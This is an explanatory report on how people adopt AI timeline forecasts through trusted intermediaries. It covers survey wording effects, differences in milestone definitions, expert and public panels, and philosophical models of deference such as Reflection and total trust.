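# How people form beliefs about AI timelines through trusted intermediaries

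## What an AI timeline is and how people come to hold one

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, expressed as probabilities for different years. People usually shorten it to their median, the year by which they give the event a 50% chance. Such an estimate can be useful to a student choosing a degree or an official drafting rules for AI companies, but few people can produce one, because it requires judging trends in computing power, tests of AI systems and reports from inside the companies that build them. So most people get their view, wholly or partly, from a researcher, a company head, a podcaster, a journalist, a survey or, lately, a chatbot.

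A bookkeeper with no technical training might listen to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers at length. Patel used to urge caution about short timelines. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, "a huge bottleneck" for AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ.) On 13 November 2026 the bookkeeper would hear him read out a new essay. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 plausible. By superintelligence he means AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

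Patel gives several reasons for his timeline. Staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that its use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the gain. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. In three years, AI systems went from adding unreliably to solving, in 88 hours, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar award. Patel expects AI research to go the same way as mathematics, because in both fields a system can make progress by trying a great many ideas against a clear test of success. He argues that once AIs match the best human researchers,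 they will make so much progress in a single year that superintelligence will follow soon after.

The bookkeeper cannot tell whether the facts support the conclusion. She doesn't know how much it means for a model to "lead" a quarter of a company's research, but she knows that someone she trusts used to expect a long wait and no longer does. What should she believe now?

### A spread of probabilities

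To take over Patel's view she would have to know what it is, and "by 2030" leaves much of it open. To expect something by 2030 is to think it more likely than not, which fits a probability of 55% as well as one of 95%. The phrase also leaves out how the chances fall across the years on either side. This matters a good deal, since two people can name the same median and hold very different views of the near future. Here is an invented pair:

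| Chance that the AI in question exists by the end of | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | 20% |
| 2031 | 4% | 35% |
| 2035 | 20% | 43% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 90% | 62% |
| 2070 | 99% | 75% |

Both forecasters answer 2040 when asked for a date, but the narrow forecaster thinks the AI is very unlikely to arrive in the next five years, while the wide forecaster puts the chance at better than one in three. The wide forecaster also sees a one in four chance that the AI will arrive after 2070 or never.

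The two forecasters would also react differently to a few uneventful years. Suppose the AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, and each person simply rules out the years that have passed and rescales the remaining probabilities. The narrow forecaster has 96% left, half of which is 48%, so the new median falls where the original cumulative probability reaches 4 + 48 = 52%, or about 2041. The wide forecaster has 65% left, half of which is 32.5%, so the new median falls where the original cumulative probability reaches 35 + 32.5 = 67.5%, in the late 2050s. The wide forecaster gave the near future more probability in 2026 but now has a much later median.

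Real forecasters spread their probability over a wide range of years. In late November Patel hosted a conversation between the researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will yield systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives that more than 50%. Someone who heard only "2040" would assume Erdil expects a quiet decade, but the two men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that a plan is needed at either probability. Survey medians can mislead in the same way. The forum post *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* cites an older expert survey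 in which the median was 2047 but the same experts gave a 10% chance by 2027.

### What the date is a date for

Erdil's 2040 and his 20% also refer to different events, the first to full automation and the second to AIs that outdo every expert. A timeline is clear only if the event it predicts is clearly defined. Besides AGI, forecasters speak of human-level machine intelligence, which surveys of AI researchers have defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also speak of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other events people may be counting down to, including the point when AI has taken over AI research without human involvement, the point after which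 human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

Some forecasters define their targets by what a company would choose to do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering. The same group's harder target, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Two people looking at the same company could mostly agree on whether it had met either definition, but they would be less likely to agree on whether it had reached "AGI".

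Patel's own forecasts show how easily people can confuse different targets. According to the show notes for his July 2025 interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. His new essay forecasts something harder, AI that equals the best experts in every field, which would count as AGI on any usual definition. His view has therefore changed by more than the move from 2040 to 2030 that a listener might infer from comparing the two forecasts.

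AI also gains abilities unevenly. Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot work as his video editor. The bookkeeper probably wants to know when software will be able to do her job and when firms will let it. She can't learn either from Patel's date, because bookkeeping could be automated well before superintelligence, or firms could keep people on for years after software could replace them.

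### From evidence to audience

Forecasts reach most people through a chain in which a forecaster turns evidence into probabilities and an intermediary passes the forecast on to an audience. In this report, an intermediary is any person, outlet, survey or system that stands between those who make forecasts and those who adopt them.

The events of November 2026 illustrate this chain. METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this estimate to work out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had put a 50% chance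 on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely in 2027, and they named the METR report as the largest single reason. Three days later Patel discussed the report with his listeners. Five days after that, Mowshowitz covered the AI Futures Project, Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in one post, and put his own estimate of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

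Intermediaries handle forecasts in different ways. A journalist picks which forecasters to quote. A survey organisation publishes the median of many answers, and a forecasting platform combines its users' estimates into one continually updated number. A chatbot writes its reply from texts whose origins the user may never see. Company heads are an awkward case because they forecast from inside knowledge and also sell AI products.

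Podcasters can be hard to classify too. Patel does more than relay other people's views. He says he spent tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000, on computing for a study of why AI training has improved, and he argues for his own conclusion. Among the people he thanks for working with him on the essay is Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario. The bookkeeper would have to read the acknowledgements to learn that a forecaster had helped with the intermediary's text.

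Some forecasts pass through more than one intermediary. Christiano set out his in three lectures and on Patel's podcast. Patel summarized it in one line as a 1 in 3 chance, on the current trajectory, that within a year there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with Mowshowitz's own description of a "meaningful risk" that AI takes over in the next 6 to 12 months, then reprints Patel's line. Someone who reads no further gets Christiano's forecast at second or third hand.

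Forecasts also take time to pass from person to person, and forecasters can change their estimates in the meantime. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. METR had revised its measure of how long a task AI can complete, new models had done well on it, and one of them had impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of how capable AI would need to be to reach that milestone. Anyone still citing late 2029 that spring was giving an outdated version of his forecast.

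### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything one person tells another as true. Much of what the bookkeeper gets from Patel is testimony. Some of it concerns facts, such as what METR's staff concluded, which she could check by reading METR's report. His forecast is also testimony, but she cannot look up whether it is right.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the classic account of when such belief is reasonable. Hardwig thinks B can rationally believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it, even if B could not follow A's reasons. B then has evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry, but none for the claim itself. He argues that otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and that a person who tried to work everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A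 may rely on someone else in turn, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

For the claim that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the chain does end with METR's staff, who have the kind of evidence Hardwig has in mind. It is much less clear that anyone has such evidence for "superintelligence by 2030." Hardwig's examples include the causes of lung cancer and the lifespan of a subatomic particle, which sustained inquiry can settle. He also grants that when experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend belief or side with one of them for admittedly non-rational reasons, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree. With a timeline, she can also let the spread of her own probabilities reflect the disagreement. How far she should do so is a question for theories of rational deference.

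### Deference and persuasion

Deference means adopting a view, wholly or partly, because someone else holds it rather than because one has assessed the reasons for it. If the bookkeeper moves her date forward because Patel has moved his, she defers. If she moves it because she has considered his comparison between mathematics and AI research and found it sound, he has persuaded her.

The objections from Patel's listeners fall on both sides of this line. A commenter called Jim asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI every day, since Jim did and was seeing nothing of the kind. Jim was questioning whether Patel is a good witness and offering his own testimony against Patel's. Cindy Wu, writing on X, objected that someone must define a measure of success before anyone can improve it, and that defining it well is most of the work of building AGI. Her objection would be just as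 strong if a stranger had written the essay. Jim's question should reduce confidence only among people who had been relying on Patel's word.

In practice the two mix. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) argues that the idea of imminent superintelligence deserves a hearing, and begins by pointing out that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records believe it. Even a listener persuaded by Patel's argument takes its premises on trust, since she was not there when METR went into Anthropic.

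People can also mistake deference for persuasion. In the comments under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, one reader warns that people who hear a date with technical reasons attached may think they are weighing the reasons when they are only using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The same reader points out that arguments reach a listener through filters, and asks whether the speaker would have passed on the counterarguments. To his credit, Patel published a long answer to his critics within two weeks. The bookkeeper could also test herself by asking whether the argument would have moved her if an unknown commenter had made it.

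### Two beliefs about one question

The distinction leaves a person with two beliefs. Her independent impression is what she would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, without counting other people's views as evidence. Her all-things-considered view counts those views too. The bookkeeper, who has used AI at work and thought over Patel's comparison with mathematics, might put superintelligence by 2030 at 10%. She might then raise that to 30% because she knows that Patel and several full-time forecasters think it more likely than not.

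The bookkeeper's independent impression can rest entirely on arguments she got from Patel, so long as she has judged them herself. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression* entry, the idea came from a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias by Rolf Nelson, who wanted a term for people's opinions before they factored in everyone else's. Gregory Lewis later made the same distinction, between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The economist Robin Hanson noted that there are many degrees of indirection between checking something and hearing of it, and that it is not obvious which side a half-remembered encyclopedia entry belongs on. The bookkeeper's 10% is also hard to classify, because it rests partly on a METR finding that she knows only from Patel.

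The distinction still matters despite its blurred edge, because the impression can remain after a person has stopped acting on it. The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who judges a claim true, learns that most experts disagree, and concludes that the experts are probably right. The claim still seems right to that person, who cannot yet see what was wrong with the original reasoning, and the paper calls this state inclination. The bookkeeper might accept 30% and still feel, every time the software gets an invoice wrong, that the whole thing is far-fetched.

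When a colleague asks for her timeline, then, she can honestly answer in two ways. If she says "30%", the colleague may count her as one more person who has looked into the question. If she says "10% from what I can judge, 30% because of Patel and the forecasters", the colleague knows that 20 of those percentage points come from other people's judgment. The 2022 forum post recommends that people say whom they are deferring to, on the suspicion that most of the timelines in circulation go back to perhaps ten people.

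## What forecasters, researchers and the public expect

If most of the timelines in circulation go back to perhaps ten people, one remedy is to ask many more people. Several organisations have done that and published median dates ranging from 2028 to 2164. Averaging those dates would be useless because the organisations asked about different events and often worded the same event differently.

### The expert panel

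The most recent broad survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. Each month the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group took an active part in earlier studies, so the institute reweights their answers to represent the US population.

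The institute asked the panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and in which year they expected this if it happened. To count as AGI, a system has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

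The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it did. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Summarizing this as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition that AGI arrives this century. The typical expert gives that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Together these make 40%, so the typical expert thinks AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not. The same expert's conditional figures of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become 20% and 60% without the condition. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057, some seven years after the headline median. This estimate is rough, since the median answers to two questions need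 not come from the same person.

Under this wording, the date also depends on when the panel recognizes the milestone. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count, nor would one that had been on sale for two years if half the panel still doubted it. In a footnote, the institute describes the milestone differently, as the first year a commercial AI system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That description requires greater skill across a smaller share of tasks, so it refers to a slightly different event.

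### What has moved since 2025

The institute reports that since 2025 the panel has changed its view of how much AI will matter by 2040, but it does not report a change in the panel's forecast for the year of AGI. Panelists assign probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, for the century, agriculture is at level 9, for the millennium, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

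Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. It rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. These shifts are small, and individuals moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who picked "technology of the century" rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, and the superforecasters' most common choice went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

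A forecaster with a late date for AGI may still expect AI to matter a great deal. The average expert put 70% on level 8 or higher by 2040, while the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Most of the experts' probability is therefore on AI mattering as much as electricity before it can do every desk job.

METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. In the same wave, the institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The question leaves little room for interpretation because it uses a measurement that METR publishes, so the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public reflects a real difference in expectations.

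When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the three groups expected it to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. It reached that range on 8 May, before the survey closed, when METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered months before an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR's staff reported on Anthropic, so its 2050 forecast reflects what was known in the spring.

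### The public

The public's date of 2037 for long software tasks is the closest these results come to a public timeline, though few people have much reason to think about such tasks. On other subjects, too, the public expects less from AI than experts do, in both benefits and harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the next wave, in which the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's estimate was 35%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster.

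The public is gloomier than experts and superforecasters about AI's overall effect. In wave 8, 42% of the public expected it to be positive for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and about 70% of superforecasters. Fewer than half of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with nearly three-quarters of experts. The groups came closest on relationships. About two-thirds of both experts and the public, and half of superforecasters, expected people to become worse at forming meaningful ones.

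Polls on whether people like or fear AI are a poor guide to their AI timelines. A person can dislike AI because she thinks it is coming fast, or because she thinks it will be a mediocre product that her employer makes her use anyway. A bookkeeper who watches the software get an invoice wrong might well dislike it for the second reason.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Before the panel existed, people who wanted the view of "AI researchers" usually had to turn to one survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. AI Impacts writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences, which makes the sample much larger than any panel of invited experts. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Most groups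 of researchers replied at similar rates, which eases the worry that only enthusiasts or only the alarmed took part.

The survey has two main questions about human-level AI, and each participant gets one of them. One is about human-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. The other is about what AI Impacts calls "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The years by which the researchers as a group gave each a 50% chance are these:

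| Round | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round's results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports those from 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which were fourteen months apart and used mostly identical questions, the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

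The last two columns are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions, the two groups of researchers should not have differed in any important way, and the gap must come from the difference between the questions.

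The gap may come partly from wording, since "occupation" can bring to mind a whole person with clients and responsibilities, while "task" suggests something one could hand to a machine. The survey also asks about particular jobs before the occupations question, including one that the respondent expects to be among the last to be automated, which may put the hardest cases in mind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the fact that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may well have read the question that way, but AI Impacts asked only whether machines *could* be built, so the question was not meant to include deployment.

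(Sarma and colleagues are an unusual intermediary. They had language models draft most of their text, then directed, checked and revised it.)

The second effect concerns the form of the question. AI Impacts uses two forms. The fixed-probabilities form asks researchers for the year by which a milestone has, say, a 50% chance of being feasible. The fixed-years form asks for the probability that it will be feasible by a set year. Answers to both forms describe the same curve of probability over time, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance by 2060 should answer "2060" when given 50%, and "50%" when given 2060.

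Researchers' forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In the 2016 round, researchers asked for the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median of 40 years ahead. Those asked for the probability 40 years ahead gave a median of 30%. Fixing the year tends to produce later forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by ten to 15 years when the definition stays the same. Most respondents may have had no probability curve in mind before AI Impacts contacted them, and may have built one from the number in the question. If so, a median of 2047 reflects both researchers' views and the survey's wording.

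Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and someone has to turn thousands of these sets into one curve to get the headline figure. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this means fitting a smooth distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions, and that both steps require judgment. The published medians come from averaging the individual curves. If three researchers put the chance by 2047 at 5%, 30% and 95%, the average is 43%, which is higher than the middle researcher's 30% because one person is very confident.

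Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations from the 2023 round and took the median expert's probability at each date. This gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The same survey can therefore support both "researchers give it a 50% chance by 2047" and "researchers think it unlikely by 2048", because the first claim averages the probability curves for tasks alone, while the second uses the median of the pooled answers.

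The reanalysis also shows how little the researchers agreed. The middle half of their estimates ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103, so at least a quarter of the researchers appeared certain. That is hard to defend for any forecast of this kind, though some of the certainty may come from the fitted curve, since nobody had answered a question about 2103. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the distribution and never a single year.

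The fourth round took place in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

### Individual forecasters in the autumn of 2026

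Survey results lag behind current opinion, and by November 2026 the people who follow AI full time had moved to much earlier dates. Even at the start of the year, Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing-power trends fell in the 2030s, well before the researchers' 2047. Leaders of the top AI companies were among those who placed AGI one to four years away. Todd compared recent predictions with events and found that company leaders, whose forecasts people often discount as salesmanship, had been only a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected progress to be slower than it was.

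The AI Futures Project now has some of the shortest published timelines. Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that a stronger system they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. This system would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

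The forecasters reached this estimate by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures from their older, more elaborate model that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration gave February 2027. The methods roughly agree, but this is less reassuring than it looks because most of them extend figures about the same companies over the same year or so. The forecasters also acknowledged that they had not settled on why their older model had missed the acceleration.

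Some writers accept most of the evidence but think this goes too far. Mowshowitz expects something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 and would be surprised, though not shocked, if it had not arrived by then. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also complains that many of the new timelines correct an old mistake, because AI companies had been describing their pace for months and people changed their minds only when METR confirmed it.

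In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli objects to the structure of the forecast. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uneasy about the conclusions others were drawing from them. METR's staff studied how much AI speeds up AI research, but not whether an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else, which people with long timelines usually dispute. They argue that this second step requires data from fields outside AI, which a company cannot generate just by doing more AI research. METR's findings gave people who already believed this no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. To the extent that it is, AI itself contributes less, and there is less reason to expect AI progress to be self-reinforcing.

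That leaves room for a median as late as Erdil's 2040. Patel is between Erdil and the AI Futures Project.

### Estimates of catastrophe

People who defer on timelines often defer on risk as well, and estimates of risk are even more sensitive to the question. In wave 9 of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panelists answered for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans in both cognitive and physical work. The median expert gave these probabilities:

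| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Which column a person should read depends largely on her timeline, and someone who adopts a 10% risk of catastrophe from one expert and a 2050 date for AGI from another may be combining two views that nobody holds together.

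The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the slowest scenario the panel considered in 2025 describes something close to AGI by the end of 2030. If so, panelists who expected AI to stall had no option that matched their view, and the "slow" scenario described much faster progress than its name suggests. The institute's own description of a capable assistant suggests a more modest system, so the dispute is over how to interpret a long list of example abilities.

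The same critic found a second problem. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panelist might be sure what AI will be like in 2030 and also sure that 40% of her colleagues will call it "moderate" and 60% "rapid". The institute would then report that she sees a 40% chance of moderate progress. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this by asking panelists for the probability that a majority would agree.

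The form of a question can greatly change people's estimates of risk. In a 2023 test, the institute asked some members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for odds in the form "1 in X" and showed them the odds of some rare events for comparison. Their median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of about 750,000. The beliefs of two similar groups can't have differed that much. People asked for a percentage may write 1% or 5% just to mean "unlikely", and people shown the odds of a freak accident may choose something near those. Either figure could be made into a headline, but neither tells us much about what the public believes.

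AI researchers are more used to probabilities, and their answers to a similar question have varied much less. In the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey of researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That range was still wide enough for one writer to report that a majority gave such odds and another that a minority did.

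### Comparing the dates

The forecasts in the table below are the ones a person looking for a date in December 2026 would be most likely to meet.

| Who | When | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | autumn 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | autumn 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
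| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | The same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | AI succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | The same | 2028 |
| US public in LEAP | spring 2026 | The same | 2037 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI | 2027 |
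| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Roughly the same | about 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI equals the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The same population of researchers answered the questions in the first two rows, so the 69-year difference comes from wording. Wording also explains a gap of 10 to 15 years between questions that give a year and ask for a probability and questions that give a probability and ask for a year. The table doesn't show this second gap because the published medians combine the two forms.

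Differences in wording can also make forecasts appear to agree. The researchers' 2047 and the panel's 2047 and 2050 are dates for different things, so they don't confirm one another. The researchers considered every task, including plumbing and surgery, but only whether machines could do it. The panel considered only desk work, which is easier, but required that the system be on sale and that most of the panel recognise it. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. If both groups had answered the same question on the same day, their answers might have been decades apart.

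The gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's mostly reflects real disagreement. Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the panel's AGI are similar, since both could do nearly all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project requires more skill, and the panel requires a cost limit, a commercial release and a majority vote, which might add a few years. Those differences cannot account for the gap between the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance before 2028 and the panel's 20% chance by 2039. Timing explains some of the rest, because the panel answered before METR's report. But Kokotajlo's August forecast also came before the report and was already much earlier than the panel's, so the two groups disagreed widely even when they had much the same evidence.

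Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. In this case, much of the disagreement seems to depend on Tadepalli's question of whether an AI that can do AI research will quickly learn to do everything else. If it will, the bookkeeper's work could be automatable within a year or two of the Superhuman AI Researcher. Otherwise, AI might transform the research departments of a few companies while she is still correcting invoices in 2040.

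## When it is rational to adopt someone else's forecast

The bookkeeper cannot work out for herself whether an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else, but she may have good reason to think that another person's probability for superintelligence by 2030 is better than hers. The simplest rule philosophers have considered for such cases is to copy that probability.

### Matching the expert

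Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes treating a weather forecaster this way. Given that her probability for rain is 60%, his is 60% too, and he does the same for every other claim about the weather. Rules of this shape go by the name of Reflection, after a principle about trusting one's own future opinions. Write π for the probabilities of the person who defers, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities the expert might have. Then Reflection is the rule

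π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A), for every claim A,

where the bar means "given that". If the bookkeeper learns that the expert gives superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance, she gives it 60% as well.

The rule fails when experts doubt their own judgment. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if he is less than certain that his own opinions are the ones worth following. A forecaster can be unsure about AI without being modest in this sense. He may, for example, give superintelligence a 50% chance and be certain that 50% is the right figure. Timeline forecasters have reason to be modest. When the AI Futures Project published its November estimates, for instance, it admitted that it had not worked out why its older model had missed the recent acceleration.

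Suppose the bookkeeper wants to follow whichever of two forecasters, Ana and Ben, is the better judge, and Ben thinks it 70% likely that he is. If she supposes that Ben is the better judge, then under that supposition she is certain that he is. But Reflection requires her to adopt all of Ben's opinions under that supposition, including his 70%, and she can't be both 100% and 70% sure of the same thing. She can follow Reflection on everything only if she is sure that the expert has no such doubts, which rules out many people worth listening to.

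An obvious repair is to adopt what the expert would think if he learned that he was the expert. This is New Reflection:

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ).

Suppose Ben is 70% confident that he is a better judge than Ana. He would put the probability of superintelligence by 2030 at 62% if he were sure of this and at 22% if he were sure Ana was the better judge, so his overall forecast is 50% (0.7 × 62 + 0.3 × 22 = 50). Someone who learns that Ben is the better judge knows something he doesn't, so under New Reflection she should adopt 62%.

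New Reflection is consistent, but it also allows deference to people nobody should listen to. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who always gives 80% to the wrong one of two possibilities. He puts superintelligence by 2030 at 20% if it is coming and at 80% if it isn't. A bookkeeper who starts at 50% and knows this about him will become certain that it is coming when she hears "20%". The expert would become certain too if he learned that his own figure was 20%, so she satisfies New Reflection. Yet she would be foolish to let him bet for her, since he would lose every time.

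### Letting someone else decide

Dorst and colleagues build their account on this idea about betting. They propose that deferring to someone means preferring to use that person's probabilities rather than your own, whatever the decision. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and summarize it as "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". The bookkeeper adopts only the forecaster's probabilities and keeps her own goals, which matters when the forecaster runs a company that sells AI.

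They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust:

E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

X can be any number the bookkeeper is unsure of, such as the years left until AGI. E_π(X) is her estimate, the average of the possible values weighted by how likely she thinks each is, and E_P(X) is the expert's estimate. For a yes-or-no event, the estimate is the probability. So if she totally trusts a forecaster and learns that he puts superintelligence by 2030 at 60% or more, she will too, and if she learns that he puts it at 20% or less, she will put it at 20% or less.

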